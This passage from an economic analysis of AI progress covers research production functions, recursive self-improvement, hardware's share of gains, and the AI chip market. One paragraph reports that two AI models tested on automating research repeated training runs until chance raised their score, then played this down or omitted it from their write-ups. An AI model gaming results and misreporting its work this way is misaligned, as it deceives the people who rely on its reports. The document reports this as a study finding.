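AI performance improved much faster. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets doubled every two and a half to three years. They suspect that AI's share of the world's computing has risen, whereas their model holds it constant. As a rough indication, Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

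The good fit is weak evidence about substitution, because Cobb–Douglas assumes an elasticity of 1 and so can't show whether the true value is higher or lower. The weights may also be wrong for AI companies, which spend much more on computers than an ordinary research firm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's exponent were a third instead of 0.8, a company could make up for losing half its researchers with only 1.4 times as much computing.

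AI researchers gave computing more credit than it gets in Douglas and Verstyuk's weights. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers on how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade if one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms least. The differences were fairly small, though, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

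Whitfill and Wu also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. The rest of this evidence is inconclusive too. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly vary how much staff and computing each team gets, then compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

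### Computers as researchers

Moravec and Hanson took it for granted that researchers were people. AI agents now do part of the work, so a company can use its chips either to run experiments or to supply the labour that plans and programs them. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as:

> labour = human researchers + AI researchers that the company's chips can run

If AI could do everything a human researcher does, the elasticity would matter much less to how hardware growth affects research. A company that doubled its chips could run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort would double whether the two were substitutes or complements. Progress might not double, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. But computing could replace people even if experiments are useless without a researcher to interpret them, since AI could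 do the interpreting.

Companies have started to use their chips this way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. The potential supply of AI labour is large. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate, in *The Epoch Brief*, is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon be running worldwide if they all used cheap models.

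The elasticity is decisive if AI labour grows but the stock of chips does not. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who may then find still better algorithms. Some people expect this loop to cause an "intelligence explosion" without new hardware. But if the elasticity is 0.5, a thousand times as much labour with the same number of experiments only doubles research effort, just as a thousand times the compute did with the same staff. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if the elasticity is below 1, the loop would cause an explosion only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed human staff could have caused one too. They consider this implausible.

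Better researchers might get around the computing shortage by learning more from small experiments. The chips needed for one full-size test can run a thousand tests at a thousandth of the size, which helps if the small tests are informative enough. Human researchers already do this with mixed success, because methods that look best in small tests can do worse in large ones. If AI is no better than people at learning from small tests, the shortage remains.

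Work that only people can do is another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done. More efficient AI does more work on each chip, while more capable AI can take over more of the tasks. In the model, the share of tasks left for people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, a project can go at most ten times as fast, however many chips the company buys.

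### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity. They estimate that the increase must be about 15% per point for AI progress to keep speeding up without more staff or hardware. Their approach doesn't require knowing the whole production function.

The calculation assumes that 1% more research effort brings 1% more algorithmic efficiency, because research inputs and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. When efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, the resulting model scores about 6.5 points higher. To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points have to increase research effort by about the same factor, or roughly 15% per point.

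Each point has actually raised productivity by about 9% at most. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026, and the company's models had gained 16 points since its first coding agent in early 2025. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, but also that the gain per point is rising.

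The threshold is uncertain too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates for three subfields of AI in which 1% more research effort brought 1.2% to 1.9% more efficiency. If the highest estimate applied to leading models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, slightly below the engineers' figure. So the loop could be close to sustaining itself, but the calculation is little help in predicting when it will.

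### What AI researchers can do so far

These models require an estimate of how good AI is at research, which several groups tested directly in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which AI models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen this method, each got 3,000 chip-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

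Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol also seems to have copied older techniques instead of inventing one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then played this down or left it out of their write-ups. A company that used them as researchers would need people to check all their work.

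Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on rebuilding it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, not just coming up with one. Owen and Bye tested only one invention and gave every model the same computing budget, so the experiment can't show whether more chips would have helped.

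In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on H100s instead of older, slower A6000 chips, three times each, with a matched budget. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 on the A6000s to 4.26 on the H100s. The agent designed poor experiments and faster chips did not improve them, so the limiting input in the production function was the quality of labour rather than compute.

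Agents do much better at engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, starting from 3,290; the human record was 2,600. None found a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models by choosing better experiments and interpreting noisy results more carefully.

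Better models can also save human researchers time before they replace anyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so the newer model cut the time needed by nearly half. The task had a clear measure of success, which suits current models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

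## How much of AI's progress came from cheaper hardware?

A developer can build a better AI model by getting more computing for each dollar, spending more or finding better methods. Leading developers have done all three at once for years, so estimating how much each contributed means comparing how fast each has grown.

### Three growth rates

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, while its cost grows about 3.5-fold. Higher spending therefore accounts for a factor of 3.5, and the remaining factor of 5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43 a year comes from getting more compute per dollar. Epoch AI's direct measurement of AI chips gives a similar figure, 1.49.

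Logarithms turn these factors into shares because they turn multiplication into addition. If cheaper chips double a project's compute and a bigger budget multiplies it by four, the compute has doubled three times, once because of the chips and twice because of the budget. Capability also rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

The same calculation can include better algorithms. A method that needs a third of the compute for the same result is as useful as three times as many chips. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. The table assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a common estimate.

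| Source of growth | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of growth in compute | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43-fold | 0.36 | 22% | 13% |
| More spending | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 78% | 46% |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 1.10 | – | 41% |
| Total | 15-fold | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |

Hardware's 13% share can also be expressed as a delay. If a dollar had stopped buying more computing six years ago and nothing else had changed, developers would now have less than an eighth of their current compute. At a growth rate of 15-fold a year, they would be nine or ten months behind.

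The sum treats the trends in compute and cost as if they covered the same models and years. It also counts everything that raises operations per dollar as hardware progress, including software that keeps chips busier. Most importantly, it assumes that the three sources of growth are independent, although cheaper computing may have led developers to spend more, as Moravec expected.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different figures. It multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 17% of that growth, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%. Spending's share is smaller here because the paper uses its average growth over a decade.

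They also estimate that computing per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which compounds to a factor of nearly 40 billion. Ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth in investment multiplies compute by only about 10,000. Hardware's share is small because spending has recently risen so fast. Before spending took off around 2010, hardware could account for nearly all the growth in compute.

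### Where did the algorithmic gains come from?

The estimate for algorithms is the least certain number in this calculation. Much of the debate began with a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and others analysed hundreds of language models. They estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible for these gains.

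Researchers trained a small transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, and the method for tracking word order. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than half.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlapped. Other researchers' estimates for better data and a few other inventions bring the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

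Their next experiment tested whether the gains depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to more than 20 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute for either model. A transformer with four of its parts changed back to older versions was less efficient than the modern one by about the same factor at every size.

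The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised increasing model size much faster than the amount of text. In 2022 DeepMind showed that the two should grow at the same rate. The two approaches work about equally well at the small scales OpenAI tested, but OpenAI's wastes more compute as the budget grows.

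Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

> 352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (more text per parameter) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors account for 88% of the total on a log scale. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, but much closer to it than the results of the small experiments.

### Why hardware deserves part of that credit

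When a new design's advantage grows with scale, part of the credit for its gains belongs to the growth in compute. Suppose a design needs a tenth of the old one's compute at 10^16 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 FLOP, it needs only a 640th. If nobody had been able to afford more than 10^16 FLOP, the design would have brought only a tenfold gain. The other factor of 64 arose because cheaper chips and bigger budgets gave developers more compute.

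There is no uniquely correct way to divide such a gain, since it needed both the invention and the computing, but we can work out the most that hardware could get. If compute receives all the credit for the two scale-dependent changes, 88% of algorithms' share moves to compute, with 22% of that going to hardware and the rest to spending. Hardware's overall share then rises from 13% to 21%, spending's rises to 74%, and algorithms keep 5%. This gives compute too much credit, because transformers beat LSTMs even in the small tests.

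The experiments also used far less compute than real models. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that more careful tuning might make LSTMs look better. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute the gains largely to many small improvements that add up. If they are right, algorithms should keep more of their share of the credit.

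Better training data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both raised efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

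Patel and Han warn that carefully filtered text may help small models more than large ones. They also argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, since earlier designs tended to become unstable or run out of memory. Small-scale tests can't measure that benefit, so here too the value of an invention depends on how much computing is available.

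Some of the gains attributed to data come from uncounted compute. Developers often use distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the student's compute, so gains that came from the teacher's compute are attributed to better algorithms.

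### How fast is algorithmic progress?

Estimates based on real models are generally higher than Patel and Han's. Ho and colleagues used their scale of model capability to calculate how much the leading models had improved beyond what their extra compute could explain. They found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on how much they assume extra compute improves a model. It is fourfold if they use the improvement they measured for Llama 2, and twentyfold if they use the smaller improvement for Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the estimates range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

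Ho's best guess, in his article for Epoch AI, is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He warns that the data are poor. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in one month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. Whitfill pointed out that developers with more compute may also have better methods, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse in a statistical model. Correcting for this could make estimated progress up to nine times slower than Ho's 2024 study found.

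These are the shares that follow if hardware and spending grow at Epoch AI's rates and only the estimate for algorithms changes:

| Algorithmic progress | Cheaper hardware | More spending | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold a year (Patel and Han) | 17% | 61% | 22% |
| 3-fold a year | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| 6-fold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| 10-fold a year (Ho's best guess) | 9% | 32% | 59% |

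Hardware's share changes much less than the other two. Under all these assumptions, cheaper computing is the smallest source of recent progress.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute much more to compute. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Yet they found a fairly typical rate of algorithmic progress, 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year.

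Mertens and colleagues give compute so much credit for progress at the frontier because the compute used for the best models in their data rose almost 5,000-fold. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, that increase would take more than five years. The first top model in their comparison is Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. The data therefore probably overstate how fast compute grew at the frontier. For models below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues give more credit to better methods. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge fell 50-fold.

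### Falling prices for the same performance

The cost of running a finished model gives another way to estimate how much of AI's progress came from cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a test. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year.

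Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* had found much faster price declines, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test and score. But it used the price per token, and newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of the whole test, which is closer to what a customer pays.

Prices can fall because models become cheaper to run or because sellers accept thinner profits. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate these two causes. Anyone with suitable chips can download such a model and sell access to it, so no seller can charge much more than the model costs to run. The developer of a closed model controls who may sell it and can charge a larger markup until rivals catch up. If prices fall faster across all models than among open ones, shrinking markups are a likely reason.

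The table applies this reasoning to their results for GPQA Diamond (the set of science questions) and a mock version of an American mathematics competition.

| Yearly factor | Science questions | Mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part due to competition (first row ÷ second) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
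| Part due to algorithms (second row ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Measured on a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware explains 21% of the fall in price on the science questions and 15% on the mathematics. Competition between companies that sell AI models explains 9% and 37%, respectively. Moravec was concerned with competition between chipmakers, which those last two figures don't measure.

The figures for competition are very uncertain. For the mathematics test, the 90% interval runs from 5 to 26 for all models and from 2 to 11 for open-weight models. The intervals overlap so much that competition may have had no effect. The threefold gain from algorithms holds only for models that offered the best value when they came out. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given score on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone.

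Gundlach and colleagues also made a small mistake with hardware. Epoch AI had estimated that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, but they treated this as a 30% annual fall in cost, which is equivalent to a 43% rise in performance per dollar. The error has little effect because Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49%, close to the figure they used. Their data end before the rental price of H100s rose in 2026, after which hardware would have contributed less for anyone renting chips.

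### What the limits on China's chips can show

Everyone can buy cheaper chips, so it is hard to tell how AI would have progressed without them. Export controls are closer to an experiment because they reduce the computing available to one group of developers. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. If hardware matters, Chinese models should lag behind American ones.

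Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but not by much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the two groups on a single index. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, so something other than access to chips must explain why Ergo trailed Kimi.

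Other measures put open models further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of 8 ECI points, or about four months by Epoch AI's count, although at the recent pace of 14 points a year it would be closer to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable because developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

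A developer with much less computing than the leader may trail by only months. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer with equally good methods is about three months behind with half the leader's computing, and ten months behind with a tenth. Kimi's lag is therefore what we would expect if hardware mattered a lot and its developer had half the leader's compute. It would also fit a larger shortage that the developer partly made up for in other ways.

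Chinese developers can get restricted chips despite the rules, through smugglers or by renting them in data centres outside China. Outsiders can't count these chips reliably, so they don't know how severe the chip shortage is. The more of these chips the developers have, the less their success shows that AI can advance without the best hardware.

A developer can also train on the answers of a rival's leading model, a method called distillation, and so benefit from the compute behind that model without owning the chips. Ho thinks that distillation, together with generally fast progress in methods, may help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's o1 within months. He also notes an argument that distillation can't be the only reason Chinese developers have been catching up. DeepSeek does not seem to have been unusually efficient. Mertens and colleagues estimate that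 it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with about 60 times for Microsoft.

Followers can learn from a leading model only after someone has paid to train it, so the Chinese results are better evidence of how much computing it takes to follow than of how much it takes to lead. The export limits also test access to chips rather than their price, so they are more relevant to the third link of Moravec's chain than to the first.

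### Has AI sped up?

Moravec predicted that AI would accelerate. The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This suggests that AI has accelerated, although the figures compare kinds of model rather than periods.

Ho and colleagues fitted a trend whose slope could change once. In the best fit, the slope changed in April 2024, and the leading models improved 1.95 times as fast afterward as before. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. The increase in the real data also fell just short of their chosen threshold of twofold. An acceleration is therefore likely but not certain, and its date is even less certain.

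Cheaper hardware can't directly explain why scores went from rising 6 points a year to rising 14. Suppose effective compute was growing 15-fold a year when scores rose by 6 points a year. If each point takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, gaining 14 points a year would require effective compute to grow roughly 550-fold a year. For hardware alone to make up the difference, a dollar would have to buy about 50 times as much computing as it did the year before, instead of 1.4 times as much.

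The timing doesn't fit either, because most of the recent gain in AI chips' performance per dollar came in 2025, after the acceleration had begun. Epoch AI's trend for training compute also shows no acceleration since 2020. Ho writes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the most likely reason.

Higher spending may have contributed more to AI's progress than cheaper hardware did. In 2023 the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year since then. Developers got this extra computing power mainly by buying more chips, because performance per dollar had barely changed. It gave them more room to run experiments and train new kinds of model in 2024.

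Companies also started using more computing on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models on a test became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. On the science questions, the models that offered the best value improved only about half as fast when the cost of the test was held constant. Holding the cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics competition, so higher spending per answer explains only part of the acceleration.

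Training models to reason is the change that best fits the timing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that its initial benefit was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute. But Ho suspects that this training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Cheaper chips and growing budgets first had to make much larger models affordable, which took years.

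## How competitive is the market for AI chips?

AI companies pay far more for chips than the chips cost to make. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which means that for every $100 customers paid, it spent about $25 producing what they bought. Stronger competition could therefore make AI computing much cheaper without anyone designing a better chip.

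Several of Nvidia's largest customers now design their own chips to avoid paying that margin. But most of them depend on the same few suppliers as Nvidia, and some of those suppliers have no real competitors.

### From design to finished chip

Five companies design most of the world's AI chips. The other main stages of production involve even fewer, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

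| Stage | Companies | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia had over 66% of the computing capacity in use at the end of 2025 |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Makes nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (stacked beside the chip to feed it data quickly) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Together make most of the supply |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines (which print the finest patterns on chips) | ASML | The only maker |

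Nvidia's market share depends on the measure. The five designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and about half were Nvidia's. Its share of computing capacity is higher because its chips are faster than average. They are also more expensive, and accounted for about 80% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

Google shipped the second-largest number of chips, mostly for its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these chips, called TPUs, gave Google more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, therefore relies on Nvidia much less than its competitors do.

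Huawei made about 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025. Export controls cut the company off from TSMC, so it uses a separate manufacturing chain. The same controls limit what Nvidia can sell in China. In its revenue forecast for the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing there (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Huawei and Nvidia therefore compete less directly than their market shares suggest, and Huawei puts little pressure on the prices that American AI companies pay.

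Suppliers also earn large margins. TSMC reported a gross margin of about 60% for 2025, and ASML about 53%. Nvidia's chip costs therefore include other companies' profits.

The largest markup still comes at the design stage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent roughly $53 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025, including manufacturing, memory and assembly. Buyers paid about $196 billion for AI chips that year, according to the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures. By these figures, components made up a little over a quarter of the price. The true share is somewhat higher, because the $196 billion includes Chinese chips whose components are missing from the $53 billion.

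### Why Google's chips look so cheap

According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google and Amazon got far more computing power per dollar than Nvidia's customers did. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the gross margin at which each custom chip would lose its advantage over Nvidia's GB300.

| Chip | Peak performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price used | Margin that would cancel the advantage |
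|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | What customers pay | – |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | What customers pay | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | What Amazon pays its partners | 47% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | What Google pays its partners | 60% |

A TPU v6e does about 93% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Google pays about $4,100 for each v6e, by Epoch AI's estimate, while customers paid about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025.

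But the two prices include different margins. Google designs the TPU with Broadcom, an American chip company, and pays the cost of production plus Broadcom's margin. Nvidia's customers pay the cost of production plus Nvidia's margin. If Google sold the TPU v6e at a gross margin of 60%, a customer would get no more computing per dollar than from a GB300.

We can also compare the chips by valuing Nvidia's at what they cost Nvidia. If the company's overall margin of about 75% applies to them, they cost a quarter of their price, and their scores rise fourfold. The GB300 would then score about 9 and the GB200, which came out within months of the TPU v6e, about 7, both ahead of the TPU. This estimate is rough, because Nvidia doesn't publish margins for individual chips and Google's price still includes Broadcom's profit. But it suggests that the TPU looks cheap mainly because Google doesn't pay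 Nvidia's margin, rather than because the chip costs less to make for its speed.

Google saves money by designing its own chips, whatever the source of the saving. A company that does this can train a larger model than a rival with the same budget, as long as its programs use the chips equally well.

### What keeps customers with Nvidia

Software is the best-known reason AI developers stay with Nvidia. They mostly write programs in general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, which pass the heavy arithmetic to ready-made routines. Nvidia has spent years tuning such routines for its own chips with its CUDA software. Large AI companies also write their own routines in CUDA to get more speed out of each chip. To switch to another company's chips, they have to rewrite and retune these routines, then check that models still train properly.

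The cost of moving software to a rival's chips matters much less to the largest buyers. Suppose the rival's chips are 30% cheaper, but moving the software costs $20 million. A company that spends $50 million on chips would save only $15 million, so it should stay with Nvidia. One that spends $5 billion would save $1.5 billion, far more than the move would cost. AI agents are also good at this sort of engineering, so the cost is probably falling.

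Nvidia's sales fit this pattern. In the quarter to October 2026 it sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds and other organisations, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year. Nvidia's total data-centre sales grew by 110%, so sales to the largest companies rose by about 70%. Custom chips may have taken some of these companies' orders, but such growth does not suggest that they are leaving Nvidia. The split between the two groups is also imprecise, because smaller clouds rent some of their chips to the largest companies.

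Networking is another of Nvidia's advantages. A rival with a good chip still needs comparable links and software to run them before it can compete with Nvidia's 72-chip systems. Google can match this because it also builds complete systems, but a new company would find it much harder.

Customers also benefit from using the same chips as everyone else. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that if a data centre is late, its chips can go to another site, because Nvidia's design is the standard. A company that orders a chip made only for its own models can't resell it as easily. This makes Nvidia's chips safer for buyers and for banks that lend to buyers.

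Finally, Nvidia has reserved a large amount of production. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia's cost of sales was about $29 billion that quarter, so the commitments would cover more than three years of sales at that rate, or less if sales keep growing. AMD and Google need the same factories and memory. If they can't get enough of either, they can't take many customers from Nvidia, even with a better or cheaper chip. The commitments are also risky for Nvidia, because it may have to pay for the capacity even if demand falls, which would give it a strong reason to cut prices.

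### Customers who become competitors

Google used to reserve its TPUs for its own use and for cloud customers who rented them, but it has now started selling them to other companies. Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 in a deal with Google and Broadcom, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 3.5 gigawatts could power about 1.7 million chips.

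TPU production is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the second. Many were newer, faster models, so their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. These totals include the TPUs Google keeps, so they don't show how many reached outside customers.

Other AI companies have commissioned their own designs. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. It also reports a claim by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, that Google's new TPU 8i performs at least as well as Nvidia's latest generation, Vera Rubin. Tan is selling the TPU, so customers will learn more from running their own models on it. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says Meta's custom chip is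 also going into larger-scale production.

Designing such a chip from scratch is hard. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* puts the design time at a year or longer, and notes that Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees. Broadcom makes it much easier by selling its design experience to anyone who can place a large enough order, which let OpenAI get its own chip without becoming a chip company.

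But this gives Broadcom considerable power over prices. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts that in 2027 Broadcom will have 60% of the market for helping companies design custom AI chips. The investor site TIKR puts Broadcom's operating margin, the share of revenue left after research and other running costs, at about 68%. Nvidia's works out to 67%. Broadcom's figure covers the whole company, including a very profitable software business, so its margin on TPUs is probably lower. Even so, some of the money Google saves by avoiding Nvidia goes to Broadcom.

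Google has responded by finding other partners, including the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. Tan admitted that Broadcom was losing part of the TPU work, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). Amazon's own design team, Annapurna Labs, also gets support from more than one outside company. These arrangements increase competition in chip design, but TSMC still makes the chips.

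AMD, like Nvidia, sells general-purpose AI chips to anyone. It competes on more than price, and has been willing to give up shares in itself to win a leading AI company as a customer. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install AMD chips that would draw six gigawatts. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. If the shares keep their value, OpenAI is effectively getting a large discount on the chips.

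Custom chips still bring in much less revenue than Nvidia's chips. Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion, and the company expected $21.7 billion for the quarter from August to October 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That is about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for almost the same months. Because a custom chip costs its owner much less than an Nvidia chip, the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in revenue.

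A company that can credibly threaten to move a tenth of its work from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs has a better chance of negotiating a discount on the Nvidia chips it still needs. But Google also develops AI models, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have to depend on a direct competitor for TPUs. That gives them a good reason to split their orders between suppliers, even if one offers the best price.

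### Huang's resignation and the regulators

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026. According to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, AMD and other rivals were already winning customers, and his departure is likely to encourage more buyers to consider them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits Huang with securing much of the world's memory and chip supply by dealing personally with other chief executives. If so, a successor may find it harder to keep rivals short of supplies.

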